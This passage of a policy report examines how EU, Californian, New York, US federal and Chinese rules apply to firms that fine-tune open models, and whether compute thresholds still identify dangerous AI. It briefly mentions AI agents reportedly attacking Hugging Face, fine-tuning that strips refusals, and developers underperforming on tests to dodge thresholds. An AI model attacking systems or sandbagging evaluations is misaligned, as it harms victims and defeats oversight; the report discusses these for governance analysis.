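If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other model. A third of gpt-oss-120b's compute is 30 times the second figure, so a modifier of an ordinary model has good reason to estimate the original developer's compute.

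A modifier that crosses the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier also takes on the safety duties. The European Commission expects few modifiers to reach the threshold at present and describes the rule as preparation for larger modifications in future. The Commission's *General FAQ* still includes the one-third rule, and *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the law firm CMS, still relies on the 2025 guidelines.

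The guidelines are less clear about how much of an RL run counts towards the limit. For an ordinary model, they count only computation that contributes directly to changing the weights. Generating attempts doesn't change any weights, but the training software can't update the model without them, so a modifier could argue for or against counting it. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines include the computation used to generate private training data, even if the developer discards the data. Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the attempts their system started, and would probably have had to count those too if their model had been in this category.

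Training a model to imitate a stronger one adds very little to the compute counted toward the threshold. The firm modifying the model doesn't count the compute that another company used to train the stronger model, or the compute used to generate publicly available records. It could therefore copy much of the stronger model's skill and stay far below the threshold.

The one-third rule also misses nearly all deliberate removal of safeguards. The longest attacks on the Deep Ignorance models took 34 chip-hours, which is negligible next to the 700,000 for gpt-oss-120b, even allowing for how much smaller those models were. But the rule is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a very capable model that no longer refuses anything might meet it. The Commission could argue this, but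 the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say, since the guidelines aren't binding. The *General FAQ* would make that harder to argue, because it says modifiers become providers specifically when they pass the one-third line.

The Commission's reasoning may put more pressure on the original developer. The Commission treats anyone who makes a large enough change to a model with systemic risk as a provider, partly because the original developer couldn't have foreseen how such a change would affect the risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee small changes, including cheap removal of refusals, and account for them before release. The guidelines don't state this explicitly or mention malicious fine-tuning.

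They also don't specify what happens when several firms modify a model in turn. If four firms each add a tenth of the original compute, their combined total exceeds the one-third threshold, but no single firm's share does.

### EU duties that depend on the use

The rules for AI systems don't depend on training compute. A firm that builds a product for a high-risk use, such as hiring, education or running critical infrastructure, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its provider. The Digital Omnibus delayed these requirements until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

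The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model inside it must sign a written agreement on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The law exempts suppliers of most free open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A small firm could find this requirement very hard to meet. If it built a recruitment tool on a downloaded Qwen model, it would need an agreement with Alibaba, which may not know the firm exists.

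Transparency duties already apply. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's guidelines of July 2026 add that an agent must disclose on whose behalf it is acting. If the agent is reasonably likely to contact people, its provider must design it to do this by default. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect, with some exceptions.

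Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that can foreseeably be made to do it without significant technical changes if the provider hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists refusal training among the possible measures. A firm that fine-tunes an image or video model and sells a product based on it therefore has a legal reason to check whether its training has damaged the safeguards, however little compute it used. There is no equivalent ban on systems that help with hacking or biological weapons.

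The Act also doesn't apply to research and development before a product reaches the market, or to systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or transparency rules, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A person puts a model on the market only if they supply it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for it. A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result may therefore not be a provider.

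### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission enforces the rules for models through its AI Office, which gained its main powers on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can demand information, test models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to recall a model, but recalling an open model could only stop new downloads.

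The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE reports in *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* that the office generally talks to companies about technical compliance first and uses formal powers when that isn't enough. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of the office's evaluation unit at 36. A unit that small will probably spend its time on the largest developers rather than on the thousands of people who modify their models.

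National authorities supervise most systems that a firm builds on someone else's model, but many countries have been slow to set up these authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

When the same company develops both the model and the system, the AI Office usually supervises both. A modifier that crossed the one-third line could therefore come under the AI Office instead of a national authority, and the possible fines would change too. For small firms, the Act limits fines for most breaches of the system rules to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower. A firm with €1 million in turnover could be fined at most €30,000 for such a breach, but as the provider of a general-purpose model it could in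 theory be fined up to €15 million. Fines must be proportionate, so the Commission is very unlikely to impose anything close to that.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Foundation models are broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. At the speed assumed earlier for gpt-oss-120b, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million H100-hours and cost about $160 million at $2.35 an hour.

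Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: publish a framework for managing risk, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law addresses harm on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, for example from a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human involvement.

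SB 53 requires the framework and the risk assessments only from large developers, which PolicyRisk describes as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025). SB 53 caps these penalties at $1 million per violation.

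California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, 10²⁶ FLOP of computing power to train a model. Someone who downloads a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and trains it for an afternoon uses far less than that, so they have no duties under SB 53, even though the model's total is above the threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that this total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning or other modifications. Large companies that build one model on top of another therefore can't avoid the law by splitting the training into stages.

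SB 53 doesn't exempt open models, but most of them are probably too small to fall under it. OpenAI is a large frontier developer because of its other models, but it wouldn't have to publish the report that SB 53 requires for a new frontier model if it released a model like gpt-oss-120b today. The law also doesn't require any particular safety test. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this approach as starting with transparency to collect the evidence that later regulation would need.

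An older California law is more relevant to small firms. According to the summary at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53*, anyone who makes a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available to Californians has to post documentation about the training data on their website. The law has no compute threshold or revenue test, and its definition of a substantial modification includes fine-tuning that materially changes what the system can do. A firm that sells a fine-tuned agent to the public would have to describe the data it used, but not how the training affected the model's refusals.

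New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that the legislature first passed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one, meaning trained on its outputs, using more than $5 million in compute. The bill would therefore have covered some imitation training, but only by developers that had already spent more than $100 million.

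Hochul signed the bill on the condition that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law by replacing the spending test with a $500 million revenue test. The law requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The original bill did not cover a firm that trains an agent for a few thousand dollars, and the amended law is even further from covering one.

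### The federal review

The US has no general federal law on training or releasing AI models. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for new frontier models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that open-weight models made by US companies were exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

If the report is right, the review leaves out the models whose developers have the least control after release. The government may have reasoned that strict checks would hold back US open models while Chinese ones spread freely, but it hasn't published a justification. Without access to the framework, outsiders can't tell how the review treats a foreign open model or a US company's modified version of one. In either case, a company that refused to take part would face no legal penalty. Small developers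 who modify open models have no materials to submit for review and no one to receive them.

### China

China has no compute threshold. Its main generative AI regulation, from 2023, applies to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Companies that use the technology only internally or for research are exempt. Providers are responsible for the content their services produce, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration, which also oversees online censorship, enforces the regulation with several other agencies.

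The regulation covers services, so it doesn't settle whether a company may publish a powerful model's weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping said China must encourage open source, but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Observers who quote only the first half have read the speech as a full endorsement of open models.

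The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights by legal or other means. Webster concludes that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases have brought Chinese companies users, investors and talent, and the government may enjoy seeing them undercut expensive American models.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, since people in China can reach a large audience only through closely monitored platforms, whatever model they use. The threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests seems a more likely reason. If officials change their minds, they might act before a release without publishing any rule, so foreign firms that depend on Chinese models could have little warning.

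### A five-person firm

Suppose five people in Dublin download Qwen3.5-9B and train it to fix software, with a run like the longest one in the SWE-Gym experiment. They plan to sell the agent in Europe and the United States.

They first need to check the EU's one-third rule. If Alibaba hasn't disclosed the model's training compute, the Commission lets them estimate it at the usual six operations per parameter for each training token. Two small language models in the guidelines' examples used 36 trillion tokens. With the same amount, the original training would come to

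6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

and a third of that is about 6.5 × 10²³. The firm's run needed roughly 9 × 10¹⁹, nearly 7,000 times less. Even under the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²², it could do about 350 such runs, which would cost around $770,000 in chips at the median rental price.

The firm is therefore the provider of a system, but not of a model. It must help its staff understand the AI they work with. If the agent writes to people, for example to ask the maintainers of a software project about a bug, the agent must disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents. The firm also needs to check whether the duty to mark generated text applies to what its agent writes.

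California's SB 53 doesn't apply to the firm, but if the firm offers the agent to the public, the state's older law on training data would require it to describe the tasks it trained the agent on. The firm has no duties under New York's RAISE Act or the federal review. China's generative AI regulation would apply only if the firm offered the agent to the public there, and a foreign firm of five people would probably find a Chinese partner or not offer the agent there.

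None of these laws would make the firm test whether its training had weakened the model's refusals. The experiments with search agents suggest that the firm might not notice the weakening without a test, because those agents still refused harmful requests in ordinary chat. A customer could ask for such a test in a contract, and a cautious firm might run one voluntarily.

The firm's position could be very different with another base model, because some developers' licences exclude the EU. If the original developer has clearly ruled out use on the EU market and the firm builds its product on the model anyway, then under the guidelines the firm counts as the provider of the whole model. It would be responsible for the copyright policy and the summary of training data, even if it had done no training itself and didn't know what the data were.

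If the firm adapted its agent to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system once the rules for such systems take effect in December 2027. It would then need risk management, detailed documentation and the agreement with Alibaba, which together could easily cost more than the training.

Publishing the trained weights for free would add few legal duties. The firm would still be below the one-third threshold, and the exemption for open-source systems would remove most of the other duties. This would hold even if the firm had deliberately removed the model's refusals, as long as the system avoided high-risk uses and the banned kinds of content.

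### Criminal, product and sector law

Other laws apply no matter how a firm trained its agent. Breaking into a computer network is a crime in every EU country and under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whether a person does it by hand or tells an agent to do it. Selling a tool made for that purpose can be a crime too. These laws generally require intent, so they are hard to apply when an agent breaks into a system nobody told it to attack. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, 高 reported.

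A victim can sue a careless firm for negligence even if it meant no harm. In the EU, a new directive on product liability also treats software as a product. Member states must apply it to products sold from December 9, 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, and a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is liable as if it had made the product. The directive could matter more to the firm in Dublin than anything in the AI Act, because it has no compute threshold and no exemption for small companies that sell what they modify. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, but only for private individuals, so a business customer whose files the agent deleted would have to rely on its contract.

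Sector rules also apply. An agent that diagnoses patients may need approval as a medical device. An employer can't discriminate against job applicants, even if software makes the decision. A firm that trains on customer records in Europe has to follow data protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes false claims about its product's safety.

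These laws are much weaker against a person who publishes an altered model anonymously and for free than against an identifiable business with something to lose. The product liability directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In a criminal case, a prosecutor would usually have to prove that the uploader meant to help with a crime or knew about it, and courts have rarely had to decide whether advertising a model as one that never refuses is enough to prove that.

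## Do compute thresholds still work?

A firm like the one in Dublin uses far less compute than any threshold, and the people who argued for thresholds didn't expect them to cover it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, which makes the fullest case for them, recommends counting only pre-training compute and ignoring later changes by other developers. When it was published in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so leaving it out made little difference to the total.

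### The case for counting compute

Regulators have to choose a few models for closer attention before anyone knows what those models can do. Compute is useful for this because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of data. Duties such as protecting the weights from theft can then begin during training. A cloud company can confirm the total from its own records without seeing the model or the data. Compute thresholds are also hard to game. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model, but it could deliberately score low on a benchmark without weakening the model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small companies.

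*Training Compute Thresholds* proposes using a compute threshold only as a filter. Developers above the threshold would test their models, and the results would determine which safeguards each model needs. The EU uses a similar filter for online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users there to assess the risks they create. The paper argues that most legal duties shouldn't depend on compute at all.

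More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A lower loss usually brings more ability, and more ability usually brings more risk. Only the effect of compute on loss follows a dependable formula. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* likewise says that researchers can predict how pre-training performance improves with scale, but not what the model will then be able to do.

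OpenAI says that gpt-oss-20b, for example, took almost ten times fewer chip-hours to train than gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model was nearly as good at coding, scoring 60.7% on SWE-bench Verified against 62.4%, but it did worse on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scoring 71.5% against 80.1%. An error of this size is tolerable when a threshold only has to separate models trained with 10²³ FLOP from those trained with 10²⁶. It matters more near the threshold, and gpt-oss-120b was trained with only about a third of the compute that triggers the EU's safety duties.

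### A small run and the legal lines

The longest SWE-Gym run used at most 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the total if the chips had worked at full speed for all 50 hours. An estimate based on the number of tokens gives about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Legal line | FLOP | Multiple of the ceiling | Multiple of the token estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, basic duties for model developers | 10²³ | 28 | 1,100 |
| EU, a third of the line for safety duties | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 35,000 |
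| EU, safety duties | 10²⁵ | 2,800 | 110,000 |
| California, frontier models | 10²⁶ | 28,000 | 1.1 million |

Legislators couldn't fix this by lowering the threshold, because a threshold of 9 × 10¹⁹ operations would cover a large share of the world's machine learning students. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs that many operations in less than three days, for about $150.

A richer modifier might cross some of the lines. The attacker in OpenAI's worst-case test had a budget of seven figures, meaning between $1 million and $10 million. At SemiAnalysis's price of $2.35 an hour and the same 40% speed, the costs are:

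| Line to cross | H100-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A third of gpt-oss-20b's training compute | about 70,000 | $165,000 |
| A third of gpt-oss-120b's training compute | 700,000 | $1.6 million |
| A third of 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.3 million | $5.4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $16 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $163 million |

In 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* estimated the last two at $7 million and $70 million, using a rental price of $1.80 that it called rather optimistic.

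On these figures, a seven-figure budget is enough to cross the EU's one-third line for gpt-oss-120b. But 40% is a reasonable speed for pre-training, and RL is much less efficient. When Chen and colleagues trained a large open model on 256 chips, only 64 of the chips updated the weights, and those ran at about a tenth of their peak speed. Averaged over all the chips, that comes to

0.25 × 0.1 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600 = 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per chip-hour,

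a sixteenth of the rate assumed in the table. If the law counts only the computation that changes the weights, a modifier with equally wasteful software would have to spend about $26 million to reach a third of gpt-oss-120b's training. Counting the generated attempts as well, including the 60% that the system threw away, would bring this down to roughly $14 million. A modifier with efficient software could cross the line for a few million.

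Whether a developer that spends seven figures modifying a model becomes a provider under EU law therefore depends on the quality of its software and on a counting rule that the Commission hasn't settled. Neither factor has much to do with how dangerous the modified model is.

The one-third rule also sets the lowest threshold for the weakest models. A company that spent $200,000 efficiently training gpt-oss-20b on Portuguese tax law could become the provider of a new model. Somebody who spent $5 million training a much stronger open model to break into networks would remain a modifier if the original had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The rule is a reasonable test of whether the result is in effect a new model, but not of whether it is dangerous.

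California considered an absolute threshold instead. Under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would eventually have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million. This test would, by definition, have excluded the attacker OpenAI assumed.

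Both approaches face the same difficulty, which is that using less compute makes a model weaker only if the developer trains it from scratch, and a modifier starts from weights that someone else has trained. A law that counts only the modifier's own compute will cover almost no modifiers, but adding the original developer's compute will bring in every hobbyist who spends an afternoon adjusting a large model.

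### More ability from each operation

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy staff. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were still writing laws on the assumption that larger pre-training runs would produce better AI, while companies were turning to methods such as reasoning at length.

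Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably made by training GPT-4o to reason. o1 scored 77% on GPQA's hardest set, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on difficult competition mathematics, up from 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI judges that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. Some of o1's gain came from longer answers, so the comparison slightly overstates the effect of the training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows that effect more clearly. RL with about a fifth of the base model's pre-training compute raised the base model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

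Defenders of thresholds can reply that RL needs a strong base model, which still takes a great deal of compute to train. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times more training compute. It suggests that regulators leave a margin of about tenfold for future improvements. It also predicts that such improvements won't let a model overtake one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

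Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggest that the margin needs to be generous. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower pre-training loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's internal measure of capability (137 against 149). Ranking the two models by their pre-training would therefore have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute either model took, so the prediction about orders of magnitude may still hold.

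RL weakens compute thresholds less when small teams do the training, because the models they download have usually had a lot of RL already. It weakens them more when a developer has a good base model that has had little training in a particular skill. Z.AI, for example, more than doubled its model's score at developing attack code without changing the base model. Training of this kind can make a model just below a threshold much more dangerous while barely adding to its compute count.

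Compute counts may regain some of their value if RL keeps growing. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to soon become the largest part of total training compute at leading companies. A law that counts all training, as the EU's does, would then include that compute, while a law that followed the advice to count only pre-training would miss most of it. That advice looked practical in 2024 but now looks like a mistake for large developers, though nobody can re-measure every fine-tuned copy.

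### Compute that somebody else spent

A model can also acquire ability from another model through knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce a large teacher model's probabilities for each token. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Epoch AI points out that most rules count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher.

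Training on a teacher's written output has a similar effect, so the compute used to train GLM-4.6 doesn't count towards SERA's training compute. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs, the compute Anthropic used to train Fable doesn't count towards Kimi K3's total either.

Some of the uncounted compute is the developer's own. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that GPT-4o had written, and generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which first used the 10²⁶ threshold and is no longer in force, did not. Companies also train reward models, which score attempts that no program can check, and use models to write whole training environments, but counting rules mostly leave out the compute this takes.

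A student usually ends up weaker than its teacher, as SERA did, so somebody still has to train the stronger model at full cost. A compute threshold can therefore still work if its purpose is to find the companies with the best models. It doesn't help a regulator worried about the student, which can be dangerous without being the best.

Legislators could add the teacher's compute to the student's. But SERA's total would then include all the compute used to train GLM-4.6, and so would the total for any student project that copied a few hundred of GLM-4.6's answers. Counting only a fair share would require a way to work out how much each source of compute contributed, which Epoch AI says researchers understand poorly even within a single company's training.

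### Compute spent on each answer

Training compute is fixed once the weights are finished, but a user can still decide how long the model thinks. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have three settings for this. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, they scored as follows without tools:

| Reasoning setting | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 37.1% | 50.4% |
| Medium | 72.1% | 80.0% |
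| High | 91.7% | 92.5% |

The smaller model on its high setting easily beats the larger one on medium, with about a tenth of the training. The effect is smaller for agents but still large. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b scored 47.9% on low and 62.4% on high, a bigger gain than training produced in any of the SWE-Gym runs. Tools can also add ability without further training, as a product such as Claude Code does for the model inside it.

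Most recent models can think for longer, so longer thinking raises their capabilities more than it changes their ranking. A regulator can allow for this by setting the threshold according to what finished products can do, as *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends. The person running the model pays for every extra token, which limits how many people can use longer thinking at scale. This limit is weaker for open models because some of them cost very little to run.

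### Lines that go out of date

As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold was meant to be above the best models of the time, so that governments would learn about the next generation early.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that many used considerably less and that the total includes RL. One commenter points out in a reply that "most" does not rule out the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Still, some of the models below the threshold advanced the state of the art when they came out.

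Under California's SB 53, a company can therefore release one of the world's most capable models without publishing the report the law requires for a frontier model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, so it probably covers more of these models, but some of those trained with "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could be close to it.

Rising efficiency is in principle the easiest objection to answer, because legislators can change the threshold. They would have to decide whether to lower it to account for better algorithms or raise it so that cheaper computing doesn't push more and more small companies above it. The European Commission has the power to change its threshold but hasn't used it. In California, changing the threshold now takes a new law, because the legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation. A committee analysis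 from the California State Assembly lists that removal among the amendments that answered the bill's opponents.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods improve efficiency only slightly in small training runs but much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. A newcomer with a small budget therefore can't expect to match Anthropic's efficiency gains when training from scratch. People who modify existing models don't have this problem, because the weights they download already include those gains.

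backslashN draws a gloomier conclusion about international agreements, many of which would rely on monitoring large groups of chips. If a leading model takes well under 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller groups of chips become important. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would take 10,000 H100s about two months. Inspectors might notice 10,000 chips, but they have no realistic way to notice the eight that trained the SWE-Gym agent, which look like any other rental.

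### What the line can do before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the compute used to train it has almost no bearing on what happens next. Removing the model's safeguards takes less compute than any proposed threshold.

But a threshold can still affect the decision to publish. A developer above the EU's threshold has to test the model and reduce its risks, and it can do both while it still has the only copy. Once others have copies of an open model, the developer can't add protections to them, so a duty that applies before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. However, the original developer's compute determines whether the duty applies, even though the danger depends on what others can later do by modifying the model.

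### Developers, models and modifiers

People who disagree about compute thresholds often want them for different purposes. One purpose is to identify the companies working on the most advanced AI, and thresholds still do this fairly well. Training at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars once failed runs and salaries are included, and Epoch AI expects the best models to keep coming from the biggest spenders. Misclassifying a single model matters little for this purpose, because a company needs only one model above the threshold to come to a regulator's attention. If Anthropic's largest model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, SB 53 covers Anthropic however efficiently it trained the others.

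Finding dangerous models is harder, and compute thresholds have become worse at it, as GLM-5.3's gains in hacking showed. The California Legislature anticipated part of the problem in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. The EU addresses the problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold, but this works only if somebody tests the model and tells the Commission.

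Compute thresholds can't be used, at any level, to identify who is modifying models in dangerous ways. Eight chips running for two days can produce an agent that fixes bugs or one that exploits them, depending on the tasks and the reward, and both runs would use the same number of operations.

The main alternatives to a compute line have different strengths:

| Rule based on | Finds frontier developers | Finds dangerous models | Finds small modifiers |
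| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Mostly | Sometimes | No |
| Company size | Mostly | Only at large companies | No |
| Tests of capability | Yes | Yes, if the testers are thorough | Only if someone tests the modified copy |
| Perplexity | Yes, if they publish it | Sometimes | No |

### Regulating the company

A law could set duties for any company that spends or earns more than a set amount, instead of deciding which models are dangerous. Epoch AI lists this among the options for policymakers because it avoids arguments about which operations count toward a compute threshold. The same duties would cover distillation, RL and models used only internally, and a developer couldn't escape them by moving compute from one stage of training to another.

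SB 53 already bases its most demanding duties on both company size and compute. While amending the bill, the legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. Revenue is an awkward measure for open models, since a company can give away a very capable model and earn little from it. Spending on research or chips would be a better sign of what a company can build, but it would be harder for outsiders to check.

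A small company that modifies a model falls outside any such law, because these laws are partly meant to spare small companies. California may be moving away from that exemption. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Read literally, that would include a five-person company selling a fine-tuned coding agent. But the rest of the announcement is about powerful models and AI that designs its successors, so the legislature would probably add a size limit. Even without one, there would be no company to inspect when a person uploads an altered model anonymously.

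### Testing the model

Testing what a model can do measures its danger more directly than compute or revenue does. But a developer can only test a model after training it, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. *Training Compute Thresholds* therefore says testers should fine-tune the model and give it tools to bring out its full ability. If the test result triggers legal requirements, a developer that wants to avoid them also has a reason to make the model do badly.

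Regulators can't test a small modifier's agent unless they know it exists, and nobody registers fine-tuned models. This is a bigger obstacle than the cost of testing. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network would cost about $460 in computing with a model like GLM-5.2, less than the chips for the shortest SWE-Gym run, though staff and expertise cost more.

Testing the original model once, after training it to be as harmful as possible, is more practical because the result applies to anyone who later modifies the model with similar skills and money. A regulator could require this test without having to find those people. The regulator would still need a rule for deciding which models to test, and training compute remains an easy way to make the first selection if the threshold is low enough to include models like gpt-oss-120b.

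### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure for slowing down the most advanced AI. Perplexity describes how uncertain a language model is about the next token. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each actual token).

Log-perplexity is another name for the pre-training loss. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of either mean better prediction.

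*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression of text, and expects more of them when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

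One clear advantage of perplexity thresholds over compute thresholds is that they don't go out of date in the same way when algorithms improve. A more efficient algorithm makes a company's models better without using more operations, so the improvement lowers their perplexity but doesn't show up in their compute.

Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.69. If another's splits it into 1,600, the figure is 0.56, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim says this is happening, since Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would solve most of the problem if everyone used the same text and nobody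 had trained on it.

Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss figures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that pre-training loss does not reflect the effects of RL. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability measure and GPT-4o scored 127. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

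Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure, for example by changing the training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as good. This is a serious weakness compared with compute, where companies have to give something up to stay below the line. A limit on pre-training would also push companies towards more RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

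Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and the capability scores are its own, so its figures call for some caution. The basic point about RL doesn't depend on them, because pre-training loss by definition leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

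None of this would identify a small modifier. A custom agent has the same pre-training loss as the model it came from, whether the modifier taught it to fix software or removed its refusals, and Kaplan's additional measures apply to companies that test their models and publish the results. Both proposals are meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can supervise it. They could still limit what small teams can build by keeping some base models from being trained, which would leave those teams with fewer models to modify. But the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models would have to accept the limits too.

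## Proposals for governing open models and custom agents

In July 2026, reports spread that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with them, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the idea. He wrote on Anthropic's website that a ban would protect US developers from competition but do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Others in the industry may disagree in private. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months.

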